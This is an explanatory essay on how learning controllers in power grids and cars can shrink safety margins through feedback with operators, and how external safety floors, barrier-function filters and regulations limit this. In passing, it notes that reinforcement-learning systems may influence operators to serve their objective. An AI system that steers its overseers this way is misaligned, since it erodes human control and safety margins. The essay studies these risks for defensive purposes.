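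Engineers could add a safety penalty to the loss. If the penalty equaled the square of any shortfall below 15 percent, the reserve would settle at 13.6 percent, and if it were ten times as large, at 14.8 percent. The reserve would not quite reach 15 percent, because part of the loss would still pull it toward what operators accept.

Trying to reach the performative optimum could make things worse. Suppose operators' choices vary less when the reserve is small, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the reserve. The stable point is still 10 percent, but the optimal point is 8 percent because operators are easier to predict there. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak and the loss is well behaved, but both can be far from a safe model.

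In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that predictions can always be made that match outcomes on average, however people respond to them. But he also constructed a case in which such predictions are stable, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have a performative risk as high as that of the worst model in the comparison.

### Predicting the settling point

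Engineers may be able to predict the problem. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyzed responses that, like the one in the reserve example, have a fixed part and a part proportional to the current model. He showed that two retrainings are enough to calculate both parts. The reserve fell by 4 points and then by 2.4, so the feedback strength is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The fixed part is 16 − 0.6 × 20 = 4, and the settling point is 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10. Engineers could do this calculation before the grid ran at 13.6 percent.

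The estimate is sensitive to noise. If chance made the first month's average 16.5 percent instead of 16, and the next month followed the rule exactly, the same calculation would predict a settling point of 6.4 percent. If the first average were 15.5 percent, it would predict 11.2 percent. Both predictions would correctly warn of a problem here, but a grid that would settle just above 15 percent would be much harder to judge.

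Hardt also showed how to make retraining converge when people respond very strongly, by adding a penalty on large settings (regularization). The penalty also moves the settling point. In the reserve example, a penalty of 0.2 times the square of the reserve would lower the settling point from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. It pulls the reserve toward zero, which is the most dangerous setting. Engineers who use this method for a safety margin would need to pull the setting toward a safe value instead.

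### Operators who adjust slowly

The original theorem assumes that people respond fully to each new model before the next retraining. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the response depend on people's earlier behavior as well. Their condition for convergence is stricter:

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 0.5 rather than below 1. In one of the paper's examples, people's new behavior is the sum of 1, ε times their old behavior, and ε times the new model. With ε at 0.6, each change in the model is 20 percent larger than the one before, so retraining never settles.

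Slow adjustment can also delay the problem without preventing it. Suppose operators in the reserve example move only halfway each month from their old habits to their new response. The reserve then goes from 20 percent to 18, 16.4, 15.1 and 14.1, so it becomes too small at the fourth retraining instead of the second, and it still settles at 10. A three-month trial would end with the reserve just above the limit.

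Brown and colleagues also studied a policy of waiting for people to finish adjusting before each retraining. In simulations with three groups that responded at different speeds, waiting often required fewer retrainings but always took more time overall. The delay could help a control room by giving engineers longer to examine each version, but it would not change where the reserve settles.

### Responses that jump

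A small change in a model can cause a large change in behavior. For example, if doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a patient gets a drug. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such thresholds are common and that a stable model may not exist when they are used.

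Control rooms also have thresholds. Suppose a written rule requires operators to insist on an 18 percent reserve whenever the reserve drops below 12 percent. Monthly retraining first lowers the reserve to 11.3 percent, which triggers the rule and brings it up to 18. The reserve then falls to 14.8, 12.9 and 11.7 percent before returning to 18. This four-month cycle repeats indefinitely, and in three of the four months the reserve is below the 15 percent that the grid needs.

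Farina and Perdomo showed that a mix of models can be stable even when no single model is. A mix is stable if no single model would have fitted the data the mix generates better than the mix did. Any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight will produce such a mix, whatever people do. One such method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the reserve example, this would end the wild swings, but the reserve would hover around 12 percent, the level at which operators start to object, and that is still too low.

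Reaching a stable mix may require deploying many versions of a model. Farina and Perdomo note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen new versions a year. The number of versions required by their new method grows with the logarithm of the desired precision, which is a large improvement on earlier methods. But the people running a control room may not want to try even a few versions if some might be unsafe.

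### Controllers that plan ahead

The problem is harder when the controller is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for the results of its actions, because operators' responses can change both the rewards and what happens next. For example, if the controller schedules a small reserve today, operators may postpone an outage until next week, when demand is higher.

Mandal's *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability for such controllers. A mix of control rules is locally stable if no small change would improve it, judged by the situations it actually encounters. It is globally stable if no other rule, however different, would earn more reward under the same conditions. Mandal proves that local stability is always achievable, but in one of his examples every possible mix falls short of global stability by a clear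 margin.

A grid controller could therefore appear settled because it rarely encounters the situations that a safer schedule would create. Mandal also proved that if the controller learns only from the schedules it runs, no method can guarantee to close the gap. The smallest gap that a method can guarantee grows in proportion to g/(1 − g), where g is the weight that the controller gives each step's reward relative to the step before. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this gap 11 times larger. This weakens the guarantee for a power grid, where a controller needs a high g to look far enough ahead to account for rare failures.

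Most earlier work on this problem aimed only for stable control rules. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to find the optimal rule, the one that yields the highest reward after people have responded to it. But if the reward depends on low cost and not on safety, the optimal rule may be no safer than a stable one.

### Several controllers at once

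A grid may have separate learning controllers for neighboring regions, and operators in one region may respond to what the others do. According to Farina and Perdomo, earlier researchers could guarantee convergence only if the controllers' combined feedback was weak:

√(sum of each controller's (εβ/γ)²) < 1

Two controllers with feedback of 0.6 each have a combined value of 0.85, which meets this condition, but adding a third raises the value to 1.04, which does not. A region that tested its controller alone or with one neighbor's could therefore lose the guarantee when a third region installed the same product.

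Farina and Perdomo proved that the condition is unnecessary if a mix of models is acceptable and every controller uses a suitable learning method. No controller could then fit its own data better by switching to another fixed model. They could all still rely on the same reserve, because each is judged only by its own loss.

### An experiment with human advice-takers

The closest experiment to a control room suggests that retraining can sometimes settle in a good state. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a model on the decisions of people who already take the model's advice. They had 1,408 people choose which of 18 items to pack to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Some got advice from one of six models of varying quality.

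People achieved 89 percent of the maximum value with advice from the weakest model, which achieved 72 percent on its own. With advice from the best model, which achieved 92 percent on its own, they achieved 92.6 percent, which was not a significant improvement. If a company started with the weakest model and repeatedly trained a new one to copy people's decisions, the results should therefore improve until they settled at around 92 percent.

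However, Sühr and colleagues did not retrain any model on people's decisions in this experiment. They trained all six models on perfect solutions and inferred what repeated retraining would do. Participants could also see the total value of their own choice and of the model's, which an operator cannot see for a reserve, and some still submitted the worse one.

The researchers' warning may be more relevant to control rooms than their result. A company that judges its model only by agreement with its staff cannot tell whether the two are improving or getting worse together. It needs an independent measure of the right answer.

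### Where a control room breaks the assumptions

The basic theorem assumes unlimited data. With a limited sample, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining comes close to the stable point, and only if ε is below half of γ/β. In the reserve example, that lowers the limit from 1 to 0.5, so the guarantee no longer covers a response of 0.6. The number of records needed also rises steeply with the number of measurements in each record. With five measurements, halving the permitted error takes about 32 times as many records.

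A control room can produce thousands of records a month, but they may come from only ten people. Suppose one of the ten always accepts 5 points more reserve than the others. When she retires, the average falls by half a point, and the feedback amplifies this to a 1.25-point drop in the settling point, even though the grid hasn't changed. A longer log of the same ten people would not have helped.

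Rare failures are a problem because the controller may finish adapting before one occurs. If a large power station fails once every five years on average, there is about a 92 percent chance that no such failure will occur during the five months the reserve takes to get within 1 point of its settling point. If none occurs, the smaller reserve would look adequate in the data from those months.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) describes an earlier method, Performative Risk Control, that keeps a chosen measure of risk within limits throughout retraining. For a grid, the measure could be an hourly calculation of whether the reserve would cover the loss of the largest station. Engineers could calculate this without waiting for a failure, but it would cover only the failures they have thought of.

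The theorem also requires people to respond to the same model in the same way whenever it is in use, but operators will respond differently just after a bad scare. Suppose a near-blackout occurs when the reserve is 12.2 percent, and for three months operators accept 10 + 0.6 times the current reserve instead of 4 + 0.6 times. Retraining raises the reserve to 17.3, 20.4 and then 22.2 percent. Once the operators relax, it falls to 17.3 and then 14.4 percent over two months, leaving the grid short of reserve again.

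*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. Outside influences can make convergence easier, since less of the data depends on the model. If they always account for at least half of the data, the limit on ε doubles. But they also move the stable point, and retraining can follow it closely only if it moves slowly. Seasonal demand may change slowly enough, but operators can change their minds about a reserve in an afternoon.

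## Which limits should adaptation never be allowed to cross, and do fixed limits work?

Adaptation should never shrink a safety margin below what people and equipment need to survive a foreseeable failure. A fixed minimum of this kind, called a safety floor, works if something outside the learning controller enforces it, if it constrains the operator as well as the controller, and if the sensors it relies on work correctly. Operators and controllers can still use up any margin above the floor.

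### Why the floor belongs outside the learner

In the reserve example, a safety penalty in training brought the reserve closer to the 15 percent the grid needed, but the reserve never reached that level because the controller still traded some safety for a better fit with the operators' habits.

*Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) uses such a penalty in a lane-keeping system that learns from a driver's steering. The penalty is zero until the car enters a warning zone within a set distance of the lane edge, then grows with the square of how far into the zone the car goes. Kim, Park and Han also excluded drives that broke preset safety limits. With the penalty, the car kept more clearance and still drove almost as much like the driver. In tests with a physical steering wheel, it stayed out of the warning zone. These results are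 encouraging, but the study had only two drivers, and a controller trained this way may still enter the warning zone if doing so matches the driver closely enough.

A safety filter avoids this trade-off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes such a filter as a monitor that checks each command before the machine carries it out and a mechanism that replaces unsafe commands. Even if the learner proposes a 10 percent reserve every month, the filter will schedule 15 percent. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, a filter can supervise a controller of any design, so engineers can retrain the controller without changing the filter.

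The filter has to check people's decisions too. In the reserve example, operators would respond to a 15 percent reserve by approving maintenance outages that bring it down to 13 percent. A filter that checked only the controller's schedule would allow those outages, so the filter needs to block any outage that would take the total reserve below 15 percent, whoever proposes it.

### A worked example

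Suppose a car's cruise control learns that its driver likes to follow 0.7 seconds behind the car ahead. At 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour), that is a gap of 21 meters. A fixed minimum of 1.0 second would keep the gap at 30 meters instead. If the car ahead brakes hard and this one brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed times the delay. A delay of 0.7 seconds would therefore use up the learned gap, while the fixed minimum would allow another 0.3 seconds of delay.

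A filter that did nothing until the gap reached 30 meters would act too late, because a car that is closing in cannot stop closing instantly. Control barrier functions deal with this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) equates safety with staying inside such a region, where h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the system there, the filter requires

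dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does. Even if the learner always pushes as hard as the filter allows, h shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without crossing it.

For the car, let D be the distance to the car ahead, v the car's own speed and v_L the speed of the car ahead. With a floor of 1.0 second, h = D − v, and the condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

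a ≤ (v_L − v) + α(D − v)

Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the car is doing 32 meters per second behind one doing 30:

| Distance | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 8 m | 2 m/s² |
| 36 m | 4 m | 0 |
| 34 m | 2 m | −1 m/s² (braking) |
| 32 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (braking) |

The filter passes on the lower of the learner's choice and this limit. At a gap of 40 meters, the filter would rarely change anything, but at 34 meters it makes the car brake gently. The car settles 30 meters behind the vehicle ahead as it slows to 30 meters per second.

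The choice of α matters when the car is already too close. If another vehicle cuts in 20 meters ahead and both are traveling at 30 m/s, h drops to −10 and the filter requires braking at 5 m/s², which might alarm the driver behind. With α at 0.2, it would require only 2 m/s², but it would also restrict ordinary approaches much earlier.

Engineers have applied barrier functions to real machines, including an F-16 test jet (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter on a person's commands to a remote-controlled robot. The person uses the robot to operate one switch in a crowded electrical cabinet, and the filter keeps the robot away from the neighboring switch. The robot never operated the wrong switch in 12 attempts, but so few attempts can't rule out an error rate as high as about one in five. The filter also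 can't detect whether the person chose the right switch, so the usual procedural checks are still necessary.

### Protection with its own hardware

A filter that shares the controller's computer and sensors can fail along with the controller. Many chemical plants therefore have a separate protection system with its own sensors, logic and valves. This system shuts the process down if the pressure reaches a preset value, whatever the main controller is doing.

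Keeping the protection system separate from the main controller can greatly reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once every ten years, and the protection system fails to respond 1 time in 100. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose a tenth of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that it shares with the protection system, so the protection system always misses those errors. It still misses only 1 in 100 of the rest. An accident now happens about once in 92 years, or about eleven times as often.

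American nuclear plants operate within nested limits. A plant's license sets safety limits, the settings at which automatic systems must act before the reactor reaches those limits, and a list of equipment that must be in working order. If a required backup pump is out of service for too long, the operators must shut the reactor down or take other prescribed steps, even if the reactor is running normally. The plant's owner cannot relax these limits without the regulator's approval. A learning controller could be limited in a similar way. It could adapt freely well inside the boundary, but moving closer would trigger first an alarm, then the filter, and finally an independent shutdown.

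### What the rules fixed in 2026

Road rules contain fewer fixed minimums than one might expect. The international standard for adaptive cruise control in force in 2026 was still ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the third edition of ISO 15622. A fourth edition was out for comment, issued in Britain as BSI's *BS ISO 15622 Intelligent transport systems* (2026). Engineers usually quote the standard's shortest selectable gap as 0.8 seconds. At 30 meters per second that is 24 meters, which would narrowly rule out the learned gap of 21 meters. A standard binds carmakers only where a law or contract adopts it.

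UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions that partial automation must meet for approval in the countries that apply it. (UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe.) In its original version, it treats some margins much more strictly than others:

| Margin | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | Either always show the driver the current setting, or say at first use on each trip if it is under 2 seconds |
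| Gap to a car approaching from behind during a lane change | Be designed to keep at least the distance the changing car covers in 1 second |
| Speed | No assistance above the country's highest limit, and no default setting for exceeding the road's limit |
| Emergency braking | The car must have it, and the assistance may not suppress it |
| Driver's eyes off the road | First request to look back within 5 seconds |

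For passenger cars, the regulation requires a one-second gap behind the car during a lane change but sets no minimum gap in front of it. Cruise control that had learned to follow 0.7 seconds behind the vehicle ahead could meet the headway rule by displaying that setting, though national traffic law might still forbid following that closely.

The regulation changes often. The original version took effect in September 2024, and the first set of amendments became binding on September 26, 2025, according to a United Nations notification (2025). These amendments covered maneuvers that the car starts by itself and let some systems skip requests to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A second set passed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries had six months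 to object to the first set. If the same applied to the second, it was not yet in force in early December.

During the debate on the second set of amendments, China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records the reply that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed stricter driver monitoring but worried that longer hands-off driving would bring these systems too close to full automation. The law of stretched systems would predict that better monitoring becomes a reason to permit more automation.

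Regulatory approval does not establish how well a limit works on the road. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD Supervised, under Regulation 171, at first only for the Netherlands. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council asks how the authority monitors the system's safety in actual use.

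Aviation guidance on learning systems is less advanced. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency took comments until August 2026 on a new issue of its AI guidance, the first to cover reinforcement learning and operations where no human is present (EASA (2026)). The agency's separate proposal for formal rules starts with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. This delay seems unfortunate because reinforcement learning is the method most likely to produce a system that influences operators to better meet its objective.

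### What people choose when a car adapts to them

A floor overrides the driver's preference, but copying her driving style may not give her what she prefers either. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator. On a second visit, they rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs.

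On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. A car that copied such a driver might follow other cars more closely than she wants, and she might not recognize the driving as hers.

The study was small, and its statistical test treated each student's ratings on the four tasks as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is. The difference was significant on only two of the tasks, and on one of the others the students' average choice was slightly more aggressive than their own driving. But Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, found much the same with 32 people in a more realistic, moving simulator.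 Participants preferred a more passive style on rural roads, and the results did not support the idea that people want a car to imitate their own driving.

Passengers in a simulator have no reason to hurry. On real roads, the Boston drivers with adaptive cruise control nearly always sped when traffic allowed. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Tesla added a "Mad Max" profile with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes, a week after adding a slower one called "Sloth". Tesla evidently expects some customers to want more caution and others less. Carrier Management (2025) reports that American regulators asked Tesla about Mad Max after some drivers said it could exceed posted limits.

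A floor can accommodate both groups if it limits only how close settings can move to the safety boundary. A driver could choose a 2-second gap, gentler braking or earlier warnings, and a system could learn these preferences from her, but she could not choose a 0.7-second gap, later attention warnings or weaker emergency braking. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is a review that mentions one design that uses a barrier function to personalize cruise control to the driver's trust, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, that has no safety monitoring.

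Some settings need limits in both directions because it is not obvious which direction is safer. A car that keeps left to stay clear of parked cars is closer to oncoming traffic, and one that drives much slower than other traffic may provoke dangerous overtaking.

### What can go wrong with a floor

People may treat the floor as the target. The drivers in the Autopilot study learned how long they could ignore a reminder before the car locked them out, and a manager may see any reserve above the required 15 percent as waste. Engineers can think this way too. *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) simulates cruise control with a 1.8-second floor and counts it as an advantage that the car gets closer to that floor than with a rival method.

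A fixed minimum following gap could leave many people worse off. Suppose a fifth of drivers would follow at 0.7 seconds and the rest at 1.8. A 1.0-second minimum makes the first group safer. But if the others take it to mean that 1.0 second is officially safe and shorten their gap to 1.4, the average gap falls from 1.58 seconds to 1.32.

The best reply is to set the floor at a level where the system could operate all the time with acceptable risk, and to keep the normal setting well above it. The filter should also record every intervention. If it holds the controller back more than, say, 5 percent of the time, engineers should find out why. These measures don't prevent drift toward the floor, but they limit the damage and make the drift visible.

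A minimum designed for normal conditions may be too low when equipment is degraded. Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 m/s and the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s², stopping in about 56 meters. If a fault limits the following car to 5 m/s², it needs 90 meters, about 34 more, so a 30-meter gap ends in a collision even if the following car reacts instantly.

Engineers can address this by letting detected faults raise the floor but never lower it. If the floor also allows for one second of delay, the car above would need about 64 meters. Regulation 171 instead requires the assistance to end safely if a fault affects its safe operation. But drivers in the Japanese simulator typically needed more than 2 seconds to take over, and a car at this speed covers over 60 meters in that time. If there is time, the car should widen the gap before it hands over control. Airbus pilots faced a similar problem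 when sensor faults removed their stall protection just as their workload rose.

The filter's measurements and its model of the car can both be wrong. If its radar overstates distances by 10 percent, a gap that reads 30 meters is really about 27. In the simulation with the 1.8-second floor, the friction on the car was unknown, and a version of the method that could not adapt to it broke the limit. Some learning made the floor more secure in this case, because the filter was learning the car's physics and not the driver's preferences.

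*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studied how much of the guarantee still holds when the model is slightly wrong. In the simple case here, if the filter's estimate of how fast the margin h changes is off by at most d, h can fall no lower than −d/α. With an error of 1 meter per second and α at 0.5, the car could end up as much as 2 meters too close, so engineers could add 2 meters to the floor.

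That works only if they know how large the error can be. According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs fresh measurements with justified error bounds, a corrective action that the machine can perform, and a fallback if the calculation fails. Using different types of sensors helps because a camera and a radar are less likely to fail together than two radars. A floor is weakest where the margin is hard to measure. For example, a power reserve may cover every failure the engineers thought of but may not cover others.

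### Floors for people

If a failure leaves the operator in charge, safety depends on having enough people who are present, well practised and paying attention. Staffing, skill and attention can erode just as a reserve can, and a filter on the machine's commands will not detect the loss.

A staffing minimum should be based on the worst hour planners expect, not the average one. Two people may be enough to run a grid control room on most nights, but restoring power after a blackout takes four. American nuclear rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. Managers may staff only to the minimum, so that one sick operator puts the shift below it. The rule therefore has to state what a short-staffed shift does. For example, a control room that is one person short could postpone maintenance outages and carry more reserve capacity until a replacement arrives.

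Hours on duty are a poor measure of practice. To keep an American reactor operator's license active, the holder must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator could meet a requirement like that while doing little except watching automation. A better minimum would require specific tasks, such as bringing the process to a new setting by hand or recovering from a controller failure, and would test how well the operator does them. These tasks could be done in the short manual period that Bainbridge suggests for each shift, if the filter stays on. The learning controller should exclude these periods from its training data, because it may otherwise treat practice as evidence that the operator dislikes its schedule.

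Of the three, attention is the hardest to set a minimum for. Regulation 171 requires cars to monitor both hands and eyes, a clear improvement on Autopilot's old check for slight turns of the wheel. Even so, a driver can look away for five seconds before the first request to look back at the road, and at 30 meters per second she covers 150 meters in that time. A glance back may count even if it lasts only a fifth of a second. If such a glance always counted, she could watch the road for 4 percent of the trip and never receive a request. The regulation requires carmakers to address repeated short glances away but lets them choose the method. It also states that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

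A control room could check whether the operator knows the state of the system. At irregular times, the software might hide the reserve display and ask her which power station's failure would do the most harm at that moment, and whether the reserve would cover it. Unlike nudging a wheel or clicking "approve", answering reliably would require that knowledge. The questions would interrupt her, so they should wait while she is handling an alarm, and they would need testing to see whether they improve her supervision or just her answers. If she gets one wrong, the controller could return to a larger reserve until she or a colleague has checked the grid.
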